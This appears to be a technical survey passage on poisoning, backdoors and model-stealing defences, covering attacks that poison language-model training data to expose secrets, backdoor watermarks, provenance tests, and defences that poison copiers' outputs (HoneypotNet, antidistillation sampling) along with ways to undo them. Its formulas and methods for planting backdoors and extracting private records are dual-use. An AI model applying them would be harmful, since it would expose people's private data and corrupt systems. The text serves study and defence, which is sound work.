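Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, developed a stronger attack for secrets in a standard format, such as Social Security numbers. The attacker adds decoys, for example "SSN number for Alice is" followed by random numbers. In the most powerful version, the attacker also changes the training procedure so that it minimises

$$\sum_{\text{ordinary records}}\ell(y\mid x)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{\text{decoys}}\ell(s'\mid x)$$

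Here ℓ(*y* | *x*) is the model's loss on the text *y* after the prefix *x*, *s*′ is a decoy number, and α sets the strength of the attack. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on decoys, so the model learns that those numbers are unlikely. Alice's record is in the ordinary data, so training lowers the loss on her real number, and the model memorises it as the only likely way to finish the sentence.

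A more realistic attacker can contribute data but can't change the training procedure. This attacker puts a short string of tokens before each decoy and optimises the string on a similar model, so that ordinary training on the decoy has nearly the same effect as raising the loss on that decoy.

The third version targets federated learning, in which several participants train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a central server. One of ten participants is malicious and tries to expose another's records. The table shows the share of 100 secrets to which the model gave a probability above 50%. At that probability, two attempts would usually be enough to recover a secret.

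| Model | No attack | Altered training procedure | Poisoned data only | One malicious participant in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) | 0% | 99% | 54% | 85% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 1% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

The "no attack" figures are for centralised training. In federated training, GPT-2 Medium exposed 7% of the secrets even without an attack. Poisoning usually changed scores on general reasoning tests only slightly, so an owner who checked only those scores would probably miss it.

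These figures are alarming, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The centralised models trained for 20 passes over the data, which encourages memorisation. The attacker used about 100 decoys per secret and had to know the text preceding the secret. The description of the attack is also inconsistent. The formal definition draws decoys from numbers close to the secret, which an attacker couldn't do without knowing the secret, while the worked example uses random numbers.

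Differentially private training, which limits the influence of individual records, stopped the model from producing the secret directly. Al Mamun and colleagues say they can still get around this defence by comparing the loss on each candidate number with the losses on slightly altered versions of it. The true number should stand out because its altered versions have much higher losses.

Their results do not support that claim for meaningful privacy guarantees. The true secret ranked first only when the noise was so weak that the privacy budget was infinite, which means there was no guarantee. With a budget of 10, the secret was among the top 100 candidates but scored below the average decoy, so the attack hardly succeeded. The test does show that adding only a little noise during training is not enough to protect a secret. However, the model was far worse at predicting text at a budget of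 10. Waheed and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model lost at most two points of accuracy at a budget of 8, so how much real protection reduces performance depends heavily on the model and the task.

### From stolen records to a better copy

Truth Serum and Loss Landscape Poisoning describe attacks that steal training data. Neither study used the recovered records to build a surrogate model, so it is an inference that poisoning could help extraction or evasion in this way. It also looks impractical. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, and a copy trained on that many was still 16 points less accurate than the victim. If every record took 100 decoys to recover, an attacker would need half a million decoys to collect 5,000 records. Data that is valuable to a criminal, such as a Social Security number, may also be almost useless for copying a model.

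The evidence is somewhat better for model inversion, which reconstructs approximate training inputs from a finished model without poisoning it. Oliynyk and colleagues list one attack that used inversion to improve its queries and reached 75.4% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries and no output probabilities. An attack without inversion reached 64.2% under similar conditions. The figures come from different papers, so the difference may have other causes, but they suggest that an attacker can partly make up for missing data by querying the model.

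### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check hidden data for poisoned records. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem in federated learning and secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets parties such as hospitals train a model together without showing one another their records. A dishonest hospital can follow the protocol exactly and still submit poisoned records, which the others can't inspect.

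Tramèr and colleagues simulated this with two parties that contributed equal amounts of data. The dishonest party gave all its images the same label. It could then identify half of the other party's images while wrongly flagging 3% of images that weren't in the training data. Without poisoning, it would have wrongly flagged 24%. Hiding each party's data from the other made the model easier to poison, and the poisoning exposed some of the data the parties wanted to hide.

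Public data allow outsiders to find problems that the owner has missed. The lists of web addresses in image datasets were public, so Carlini and colleagues could discover that attackers might buy listed domains that had lapsed. But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a few hundred poisoned documents among hundreds of millions. Publication helps more once someone has discovered a suspicious trigger, because anyone can then search the data for it.

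A company can compromise by letting an independent auditor inspect the data in private and publishing a hash of the version the auditor saw. The hash would reveal later changes, but not poisoned data the auditor missed. Secrecy is easiest to justify for private records and expensive expert labels, where a leak would harm people or give a rival most of what it needs. Secrecy does little to stop copying when the data is text that anyone can download from the web, and it makes outside inspection harder.

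## Using training data to prove that a model was copied

Well-kept training data can help a model's owner recognise a copy, but they do little to stop someone from making one. The owner queries a suspect model and looks for traces of the original training run. As *Let Them Steal* (2026) points out, the copy already exists by then. The evidence can still support a legal claim or discourage a would-be copier.

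The evidence is usually a p-value, the probability that a model built independently would look at least as much like a copy as the suspect model does. A p-value is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, and tests have sometimes given tiny p-values for independent models.

### Watermarks made of mislabelled examples

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used a backdoor as a model watermark. The owner adds a set of odd examples with arbitrary labels to the training data and keeps both the examples and the labels secret. The model learns them as it would learn a poisoner's trigger, while an unrelated model is unlikely to give the same answers. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) tested a version for CIFAR-10 that used 100 pictures of traffic signs with random labels, so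 the model might learn to label one sign a frog and another a ship.

To check a suspect model with *m* classes, the owner sends it the *n* trigger images and counts the answers that match the secret labels. A model that never learned these labels matches each one with probability 1/*m*. If the suspect gets *k* matches, the p-value is

$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{i}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-i}$$

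Suppose there are 100 triggers and ten classes, and the suspect matches 30 labels. An independent model would match about ten. The chance of exactly 30 matches is

$$\binom{100}{30}\times 0.1^{30}\times 0.9^{70}\approx 1.8\times10^{-8}$$

Adding the chances of each number of matches from 31 to 100 gives a p-value of about 2.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or one in 40 million. Twelve matches would give a p-value of 0.30, which is too high to be evidence of copying.

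The calculation is correct only if the owner drew the labels at random. An independent model may classify every traffic sign as a truck, but it then matches only the triggers labelled "truck", about a tenth of the total. The owner must therefore choose the triggers and labels before training and keep an exact record of them.

In Szyller and Asokan's tests, the watermark lowered the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 82% but made no noticeable difference on MNIST.

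Watermarks of this kind work poorly against extraction. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) describes tests on four datasets in which a copier queried watermarked models and trained new models on the top label returned for each query. The copies agreed closely with the originals on ordinary inputs, but their matches on the 50 triggers fell to chance level in every test, including the tests with ordinary neural networks. A copier who never queries the model with anything like a traffic sign gets no answers that contain the watermark. According to the paper, a watermark can last through further training of the original model and still not pass to a copy trained from scratch.

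Language models have the same problem. *VertMark* (2026) reports that models distilled from a medical language model did not effectively learn trigger-based watermarks, and *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) calls surviving distillation a key challenge. *Let Them Steal* lists some designs meant to survive distillation, such as "entangled" watermarks, which tie the triggers to the features the model uses for ordinary inputs. Owners can mark the model's outputs instead of its training data, and *Watermark Basins* (2026) cites evidence that such marks can leave a trace in a distilled model.

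### Testing how a suspect treats private records

An owner can also look for traces of genuine training records, without planting any. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) builds on the observation that a classifier tends to place its training examples further from the decision boundary than new examples of the same kind. A copy is partly derived from what the original learned from those examples, so it should also tend to place them further from the boundary.

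A simple linear model shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each record has some useful features and *D* features that are pure noise with variance σ². Training adds every record to the weights, after reversing the signs of those in class −1. Each record's noise therefore ends up in the weights. When the model sees the same record again, that noise is multiplied by itself, which on average increases the margin (the score in favour of the right answer) by

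$$\sum_{j=1}^{D}\mathbb{E}\big[x_j^2\big]=D\sigma^2$$

A new record's noise has no connection with the weights and adds nothing on average.

For a single record, noise from the other records hides this difference. With 900 noise features and 50,000 training records, someone guessing whether the model had trained on a particular record would be right only slightly more than half the time. Maini and colleagues calculate that a test using the whole dataset would have about a 10<sup>−26</sup> probability of error.

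For a neural network that returns only labels, the test works as follows:

1. The owner sends the suspect model a private training image, then changes the image step by step in a random direction until the answer changes. The owner records the distance and repeats this for 30 random directions.
2. A small network, which the owner has trained on distances from the original model, turns the 30 distances into a score. Private training images should score lower than public ones.
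3. The owner does the same for *k* private and *k* public images and compares the average scores with a t-test.

The test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar c_{\text{public}}-\bar c_{\text{private}}}{\sqrt{\big(s_{\text{public}}^2+s_{\text{private}}^2\big)/k}}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average score for each group and *s* is its standard deviation. The table gives the p-values that Maini and colleagues obtained with only ten private images.

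| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The original itself | 10<sup>−42</sup> | 10<sup>−44</sup> |
| Fine-tuned from the original | 10<sup>−27</sup> | 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| New design trained on the stolen data | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| Extracted using full probabilities | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−1</sup> |
| Extracted using labels only | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−1</sup> |
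| Independent | 0.68 | 1 |

The trace remains after extraction, but it is much weaker than in a model that someone trained on the stolen data. On CIFAR-100, ten images were too few to identify the extracted copies. In most of the theft scenarios, fewer than 50 images were enough for a false positive rate of at most 1%. Testing 100 images takes just under 30,000 queries.

The owner doesn't have to change or retrain the model, but must have kept an accurate list of the records it trained on, along with similar records it didn't train on. The training records also have to be private, because a model that wasn't copied may have trained on public ones too. Keeping the training data secret therefore helps prove copying, even though it doesn't prevent it. But each test reveals some of the private records, because the owner has to send them to the suspect.

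### When independent models fail the test

Dataset inference can wrongly identify an independently trained model as a copy. Szyller and Asokan randomly split the CIFAR-10 training set into two halves with no images in common and trained a model on each. When the owner of one half tested the model trained on the other, the p-value was 10<sup>−12</sup>, far below any usual threshold for an accusation.

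A t-test rules out chance as the reason a model scores two groups of images differently, but not other reasons, such as the suspect model having trained on data very similar to the owner's. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) describes attempts to remove the resulting false positives by giving the scoring network more data or more layers, but neither removed them. The paper also found that adversarial training can cause the test to miss a stolen model.

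Szyller and Asokan warn against using the method where nobody can guarantee that the owner's data are unique. That would exclude many commercial cases. For example, two companies may buy data from the same supplier, and two language models have usually learned from much of the same web text.

### Traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing for the order of the training data instead of its content. A language model memorises text from late in its training slightly better than earlier text. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an independently trained model should not have memorised the late examples from someone else's run any better than the early ones, even if it trained on the same text.

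The owner takes *n* training examples $x_i$ and looks up the step $t_i$ at which the original model saw each one. The test statistic is the rank correlation

$$\rho=\text{Spearman}\big(\ln P_{\text{suspect}}(x_i),\ t_i\big)$$

which is positive if the suspect gives higher probabilities to later examples. The owner could work out the p-value by shuffling the recorded steps many times and counting how often the correlation comes out as high. In practice, a standard formula gives it directly:

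$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

The correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample can make even a weak correlation convincing. With 100,000 examples, a correlation of 0.02 gives a p-value of about 10<sup>−10</sup>. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so Kuditipudi and colleagues also subtracted the log probability that an unrelated reference model assigns to each text. This cut the number of queries needed about tenfold.

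The experiments covered models that third parties had fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most 10<sup>−8</sup> for 25 of 29 Pythia models and below 10<sup>−4</sup> for all 12 OLMo models. The four Pythia exceptions all came from the smallest size tested, and three of them had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Six unrelated models all gave p-values above 0.1.

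The test also revealed that one widely used Pythia model was mislabelled. According to its documentation, the model was trained on the deduplicated dataset. Its probabilities showed no correlation with the order of that dataset, but they matched the order of the original dataset with a p-value of about 10<sup>−60</sup>. An owner who trusted the documentation would have tested suspected copies against the wrong record and found no correlation. The test therefore needs an accurate log of which example the model was trained on at each step.

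Owners don't need to keep the data secret or alter the model. The test still works when an interface returns only text, since the owner can estimate probabilities from sampled answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a typical test would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for a small commercial model.

They also tried to identify a model from text it had already produced, without querying it. One method counted phrases that the text shared with different parts of the training run, and required several hundred thousand tokens. In another, the owner retrained the last part of the model on reshuffled data and compared how well each version predicted the text. This method required only a few hundred tokens in tests on very small models.

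All the suspect models in the fine-tuning tests started from the owner's weights. A model distilled only from answers is not trained on the original examples in their original order, so it could inherit this trace only indirectly. Since the trace is faint even in the original model, it may well disappear during distillation, but Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test this. The method is therefore well suited to catching someone who breaks the licence of an open model, but nobody has shown that it would have worked against the distillation campaigns of 2026.

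In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) tested directly whether a suspect model had been distilled from a teacher model. They trained some comparison models on the teacher's written reasoning and others only on reference answers, then measured how well each could predict the teacher's reasoning. The same measurement on a suspect model shows which group it resembles. At a significance level of 0.02, the test identified every distilled model. The study was preliminary, with one teacher and one type of student, and the test relied on the teacher's outputs, not on records of the teacher's training data.

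### How other defences erase the evidence

A backdoor watermark works only if the model learns a few strange, mislabelled examples. Defences against poisoning try to stop models from learning such examples, so if an owner uses both, one may not work.

Szyller and Asokan trained more than 1,000 models to see which ownership checks work alongside differentially private training and adversarial training. They tested backdoor watermarks, dataset inference and "radioactive data". To make data radioactive, an owner slightly alters some of the training images (10% in these tests). A model trained on them should have a lower loss on altered images than on unaltered versions of the same images.

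Three of the six pairs conflicted. The table shows what each lost compared with using one method alone.

| Pair | What suffered | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark and private training | Triggers matched | 97% → 36% | 99% → 30% | 97% → 12% |
| Watermark and adversarial training | Accuracy under attack | 95% → 88% | 69% → 51% | 82% → 65% |
| Radioactive data and adversarial training | Difference in loss | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 |

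Each trigger has its own random label, so the model has to memorise each one separately, which private training makes difficult. Radioactive data remained detectable after private training because the altered images all push the model in the same direction, as large amounts of poison do.

Szyller and Asokan counted a drop of more than 30 points in trigger matches as a conflict, but a watermark can lose that much and still be useful as evidence. By the earlier calculation, the 30% match on FMNIST has a p-value of about 2.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Only the 12% match on CIFAR-10 is indistinguishable from chance, and private training had already reduced that model's accuracy to 38%. But these figures are for the owner's model, and a copy would probably match fewer triggers.

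With adversarial training, the watermark survived but the model became easier to evade. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the randomly labelled triggers make it easier for an attacker to find a small change that causes an error. This fits Nakkiran's experiment, in which fitting wrong labels brought the decision boundary close to ordinary images. Planting mislabelled data to catch copiers may therefore make a model easier to evade.

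Adversarial training erased radioactive marks because it teaches the model to ignore small adversarial changes, and the marks are changes of this kind. Dataset inference worked with both kinds of training.

Adjusting the settings did not resolve the conflicts. Szyller and Asokan also tried using private training only for the real data and ordinary training for the triggers. Trigger matches returned to 97% on MNIST and 99% on FMNIST, and reached 67% on CIFAR-10. This meant that part of the training was no longer private, though the triggers contained nobody's personal data. Separating the training in a similar way did little to restore the robustness that watermarked models had lost.

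### Watermarks and defences against poisoning

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, tested watermarks against defences designed to remove backdoors. One defence fine-tunes the last layers of a model on clean data, and another, pruning, deletes parameters associated with the backdoor. The table shows how often watermarked models still gave the owner's chosen answer on FMNIST and on UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the models sorted by age.

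| Watermark | Defence against poisoning | FMNIST | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in the data | Fine-tuning | 99.9% → 10.2% | 100% → 46.9% |
| Planted in the data | Pruning | 99.9% → 71.3% | 100% → 0% |
| Added through the training objective | Pruning | 85.6% → 58.7% | 93.7% → 99.7% |

The attacker's backdoor worked almost exactly as often as the watermark in every case. In the last UTKFace test, for example, both survived. This is unsurprising, at least for the watermarks planted in the data. The researchers used a white square of the same size for the watermark and the attack, so no defence could have removed one and kept the other. A watermark with a different trigger might survive better, but fine-tuning on clean data doesn't target a particular trigger, so it would probably weaken other watermarks too.

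Someone who steals the model's weights can use the same tools to remove the owner's watermark without knowing what it looks like. Dataset inference still gave p-values below 0.05 after either defence, since it doesn't depend on planted examples.

### A rule for predicting conflicts

Testing every pair of defences takes a lot of resources, so Duddu and colleagues propose a rule for predicting which pairs will conflict. The rule is based on the order in which a developer applies the defences and whether each one acts before, during or after training.

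- **Same stage:** The pair conflicts if the later defence changes the whole model or dataset, because this can overwrite what the earlier one did. If the later defence changes only a few records or answers, or nothing at all, the pair should work.
- **Different stages:** The pair conflicts if the earlier defence makes use of a weakness that the later one removes. Otherwise it should work.

Under this rule, a backdoor watermark conflicts with later pruning, because pruning removes backdoors and the watermark is one. The watermark should work with a tool applied later to explain the model's decisions, because explaining them doesn't change the backdoor.

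Duddu and colleagues' rule made correct predictions for seven of eight pairs from earlier studies. They had used earlier work to develop the rule, so their own experiments on 30 new pairs are a better test. The rule was correct for 27 of these, compared with 18 for a simpler rule which assumes that defences at different stages never conflict.

Most of the 30 pairs worked, which makes 27 sound better than it is. The researchers therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on working pairs and on conflicting pairs. For the new pairs, it was

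$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{22}{22}+\frac{5}{8}\right)\approx 81\%$$

The rule identified every pair that worked but missed three of the eight conflicts. Adjusting the settings made one of those three pairs work, which raised the figure to 86%.

A missed conflict is the more dangerous error because it leaves a developer relying on a defence that no longer works. One missed conflict was between adversarial training, which defends against evasion, and pruning, which defends against poisoning. Pruning an adversarially trained model reduced its accuracy under attack from 77% to 46% on FMNIST and from 37% to 0% on UTKFace. Duddu and colleagues suspect that some of the parameters that store the poison also provide robustness. In another missed conflict, training a model to treat social groups equally made dataset inference inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.68.

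The rule implies that an owner can safely clean the data first and plant a watermark afterwards, because the watermark changes only a few records. Duddu and colleagues did not test this because their experiments excluded outlier removal. The owner would also have to list the watermark's triggers in the data's provenance record. Otherwise, an auditor might later delete them or mistake them for sabotage.

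### False claims and dated records

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed how a dishonest accuser can "prove" that someone stole a model when nobody did. The accuser makes adversarial examples that fool many independently trained models in the same way, then presents them as a secret watermark or fingerprint. Any model that gives the expected wrong answers appears to be a copy. The attack worked against every ownership scheme that fitted the paper's general description, including in a test on Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, Rekognition. The researchers argue that preventing such claims is as hard as preventing adversarial examples that transfer between models.

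An honest owner can also wrongly conclude that a model was copied, because independently trained models can behave alike. Kuditipudi and colleagues examined an existing test that compares models' outputs. Two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same text agreed on 80% of outputs, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned version on only 77%. The test would have given the two independent models a p-value of about 10<sup>−5</sup>.

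A dated, tamper-evident record makes some false claims impossible. Before releasing a model, the owner could hash the training records, their order, and any triggers and labels, and have an outside party timestamp the hashes. In a later dispute, the owner would reveal the relevant records, and anyone could check them against the hashes. The owner then couldn't present triggers invented after studying the suspect model as original. The owner also couldn't sort the training examples by the probabilities the suspect model gives them and claim that this was the training order, which would produce a perfect correlation between order and probability.

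An early date alone does not prove that a model was copied. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes false claims in which the accuser registers adversarial examples first and uses them against someone else's model later. This works because adversarial examples can fool models that didn't exist when the accuser made them. An accuser could also record a false training order with a genuine date. If the most predictable text came last in that order, nearly any competent language model would seem to have memorized the later examples better.

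Public randomness could close both loopholes. The owner would first commit to the trigger images or training examples by publishing their hashes. A random number that nobody controls, such as the result of a later public lottery, would then determine the trigger labels or the order of training. Because the accuser could not choose images to suit the labels, or an order to suit the text, the assumptions behind the watermark and training-order tests would hold even if the accuser was dishonest.

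The owner would not have to reveal the whole dataset. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest running their test on a part the owner is willing to disclose, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. If the owner had hashed each item separately, an outsider could check those articles against the dated record without seeing the rest of the data.

Dated records can't correct the errors of dataset inference in the same way. The owner's records can show that it had certain images on a certain date, but the test would still wrongly flag the model trained on the other half of CIFAR-10 as stolen. That model's developer would need its own dated records of where its images came from. These could answer a charge of using stolen data, but not one of extraction, because a copier can collect images legitimately and still get the labels by querying someone else's model. To answer that charge, the developer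 would also need a record of who or what labelled the images.

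## Defending a model by corrupting the copier's training data

Anyone who copies a model by querying it trains the copy on the model's answers, so the owner supplies the copier's training data. An owner who alters some of those answers can poison the copy. The copier then has a data integrity problem that hashes and signatures don't solve, because the wrong answers still arrive unchanged from a known source.

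An owner in this position differs from the poisoners described so far. A typical poisoner controls a few records out of millions, whereas the owner controls every label the copier receives. But the owner doesn't choose the inputs, and usually can't tell a copier's query from a customer's. In the extraction formula, the owner replaces the true answers $f(q_j)$ with altered ones $\tilde f(q_j)$:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(g_\phi(q_j),\,\tilde f(q_j)\big)$$

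The owner wants the resulting copy *g* to be useless or recognisable, while $\tilde f$ stays close enough to *f* that customers don't mind.

### Probabilities that mislead training

Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of being a ship, 7% a plane and 3% a frog. The owner averages these probabilities with a false answer of 100% frog, giving the false answer a weight of 40%, and returns 54% ship, 4% plane and 42% frog. A customer who only wants the label still gets "ship", but a copier who trains on the probabilities teaches their model that the picture is almost as likely to be a frog as a ship.

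Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, worked out which false answer does the most damage. They had also devised the Knockoff Nets attack. Let *y* be the true list of probabilities and $\tilde y$ the altered one. The matrix *G* has one row per class, which describes how the copy's parameters would have to change to make that class more likely. Training on the true answer pushes the parameters in the direction $G^\top y$, and training on the altered one pushes them in the direction $G^\top\tilde y$. The owner makes these two directions differ as much as possible:

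$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\|\frac{G^{\top}\tilde y}{\|G^{\top}\tilde y\|}-\frac{G^{\top}y}{\|G^{\top}y\|}\right\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|y-\tilde y\|_1\le\epsilon$$

The limit ε keeps the altered answer close to the true one. The owner can't see the copy's parameters, so they get *G* from a stand-in network instead. A stand-in with random, untrained weights worked best.

The defence was tested on six image classifiers against copiers who sent 50,000 queries. On handwritten digits, it reduced the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy from 99.1% to 69.8% and that of the owner's model by less than one point. On bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the owner's model lost two points.

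The altered answers mostly slow the copier's training and seldom reverse it. On CIFAR-10, at a setting that kept the owner's accuracy within 10% of normal, they turned the copier's training steps an average of 24.9 degrees away from the intended direction. A small step at that angle still makes about 91% of the intended progress.

Orekondy and colleagues also tried differentially private training of the original model, which protects the privacy of its training records. To get a copy's accuracy below 70%, private training had to reduce the original model's accuracy to 39%, while altering the answers lowered it by only about one point.

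The defence harms honest users more than the accuracy figures show. In the CIFAR-10 setting, ε could be nearly 1, enough to move almost half of the total probability from one class to another. This matters little to a customer who uses only the top label. But a company that sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would be choosing those cases using confidence scores that the model's owner had deliberately falsified.

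A copier can respond by discarding the probabilities and keeping only the top label. On CIFAR-10, this restored the copy's performance almost completely if the owner had left the top labels unchanged, but the copy still lost nine points if the owner had let some of them change. The lasting protection therefore came from wrong answers, which customers also receive. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes this as trading the model's accuracy for security. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaced the search for a false answer with a provably optimal calculation and disturbed the copier's training more, but the owner still has to alter answers that customers use.

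### Leaving a backdoor in the copy

An owner can also hide a backdoor in the copy while letting it work well. But copiers query the model with their own images, which don't contain the owner's trigger, so watermarks planted in the owner's training data usually fail to reach a copy.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *HoneypotNet*, got around this with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that pushes many images towards the same wrong answer. Their method leaves the original network alone and replaces only its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into probabilities. The owner trains the new "honeypot" layer by repeating three steps:

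1. The owner trains a small "shadow" model on the honeypot layer's answers, to imitate what a copier would do.
2. The owner adjusts a small square pattern, the trigger, until it makes the shadow model give a chosen answer.
3. The owner adjusts the honeypot layer so that it answers normally on ordinary images and gives the chosen answer on images with the trigger.

In the last step, the honeypot layer *H* minimises

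$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\ell\big(H(x),F(x)\big)+\ell\big(H(x+\delta),y_{\text{target}}\big)\big]$$

where *F* is the original model, δ the trigger and $y_{\text{target}}$ the chosen answer. The answers to ordinary images then carry faint traces of the same weakness, and a copy trained on them acquires it. The owner needs neither the original training data nor any idea of who is copying. In the tests, the owner used 5,000 images from one public collection and the copier sent 30,000 from another.

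| Dataset | Copy's accuracy: no defence → HoneypotNet | How often the trigger worked on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0% → 82.3% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.7% → 50.6% | 85.7% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 61.3% → 60.0% | 78.3% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 73.3% → 69.0% | 79.1% |

These copies came from Knockoff Nets. Across five attacks, the trigger worked between 57% and 92% of the time, including on copies trained only on top labels. On the three datasets with many classes, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time on Knockoff Nets copies of undefended models, so the defence had planted the weakness. Wang and colleagues also tried one method of detecting backdoors and one of pruning them, and neither worked.

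HoneypotNet lets the owner recognise a stolen copy and make it fail on demand, in what Wang and colleagues call a "reverse attack". It doesn't stop theft, since the copies were nearly as accurate as before. Wang and colleagues write that the method adds no security risk to the original model, because the backdoor is only in the honeypot layer. But customers use the honeypot layer, which is explicitly trained to respond to the trigger, so an outsider who discovered the trigger could use it to evade the owner's own service.

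Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Honeytrace*, mark copies without any training. The owner keeps a secret set of composite images, made by splicing ordinary ones together. For each query, the owner measures how closely its internal features resemble those of the composites, on a scale *s* from 0 to 1, and mixes the real scores with the scores of a chosen class:

$$\text{output}=(1-s^{\alpha})\cdot\text{real scores}+s^{\alpha}\cdot\text{scores of the chosen class}$$

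With α above 1, the change is tiny unless the resemblance is strong. The owner also randomly switches the answer to the chosen class, with a probability that rises with *s*. No single answer reveals the rule, but a copy trained on thousands of them learns that the more an image resembles a composite, the more likely the chosen class is. The copy then assigns the composites themselves to that class, although it was never trained on one.

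| Dataset | Owner's accuracy | Basic copy's accuracy | Mark worked on basic copy | Lowest rate in ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 83.2% | 65.0% | 36.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 47.0% | 52.4% | 29.6% |
| CUB-200 | 80.1% | 42.6% | 52.8% | 25.6% |

On Caltech-256, the mark worked in 59.6% of tests of the basic copy. The method also made some copies less accurate. On CUB-200, the basic copy was about 30 points less accurate than basic copies of models with four other watermarks, which were 73% to 74% accurate. The protected model itself was about two points less accurate on CUB-200 than models with three of those other watermarks. Xu and colleagues give no accuracy for an unprotected model, so it isn't clear how much accuracy customers lose in total.

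The lowest rate matters because a weak mark takes many queries to prove. The paper's formula for the number of test queries is

$$N=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the rate at which the mark works and the *z* values set the permitted error rates (this α is unrelated to the one above). With at most one false accusation in 10,000 and one missed copy in 100, a 25.6% mark needs about 1,180 queries, while a 4% mark needs about 48,000. The paper's own table gives half these numbers, but the ratio is the same.

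### Words that teach the wrong lesson

A chatbot usually returns text without probabilities, so its owner has to alter the choice of words. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this while the model writes. The owner uses a small "proxy" model to stand in for the copy and measures its loss on a task worth protecting, such as mathematics. The owner wants words that would raise this loss if the proxy trained on them.

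Testing every possible word by retraining would take far too long, so Savani and colleagues use a shortcut. They make a second version of the proxy, with parameters shifted slightly in the direction *g* that makes it worse at the task. Each candidate word *x* gets the score

$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\ln p(x;\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\ln p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

The score is positive if the worsened proxy finds the word more likely than the ordinary proxy does. To a close approximation, training on such a word would push a copy towards the worsened version. The chatbot then picks its next word with a probability proportional to

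$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\ln p(x;\theta_T)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

where $\theta_T$ are the chatbot's own parameters, τ controls how random its writing normally is, and λ sets the strength of the poison. Suppose that τ is 1 and the chatbot would write "12" with probability 0.7 and "13" with probability 0.3. If λ times the score is 0 for "12" and 1 for "13", the probability of "13" rises to 54%. If 12 was correct, the customer now usually gets a wrong number.

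The experiments used a seven-billion-parameter chatbot and a three-billion-parameter proxy, both based on Qwen models, and a copy from a different family, Llama. The tests were GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH (competition problems). In one comparison, training on the chatbot's answers made the copy worse, while the chatbot itself stayed 70% accurate. Making the chatbot write more randomly did the same harm to the copy only when the chatbot's own accuracy had fallen to 20%.

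Several successors appeared in 2025 and 2026. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) describe defences that retrain the chatbot, rewrite its reasoning afterwards, or learn a transformation of its word probabilities. They also report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, revealed that the company's interface silently added made-up tool descriptions to the model's instructions in some sessions. They count this as a deployed defence of this kind. They found that researchers had tested nearly all these defences only against a copier who asks each question once and trains on the unaltered answers.

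### What a copier can undo

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against copiers who make more effort. The poisoned text often contained repetitive passages. Deleting them took no extra queries and made the copy better than a model never trained on the text, at every defence setting that left the chatbot at least 70% accurate. When copiers also asked again after wrong answers, using twice as many queries as questions, copies recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings. With more queries and an interface that let users supply the first word of the answer, they recovered almost completely at all five.

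An owner can't easily solve this by limiting queries, because honest customers need repeat queries too. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts on average to get a correct answer, if attempts are independent. At 72%, it needs 1.39, or 11% more. The stronger the poison, the more repeats the owner has to allow, and a copier can use the same allowance. Repeats help customers only if they can recognise a wrong answer.

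Someone copying an image model can average its answers to several slightly altered versions of a picture. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CUB-200, averaging cut one earlier watermark's success rate from 69.4% to 4.0% and another's from 50.4% to 1.6%. Neural Honeytrace's success rate fell less, from 52.8% to 34.2%.

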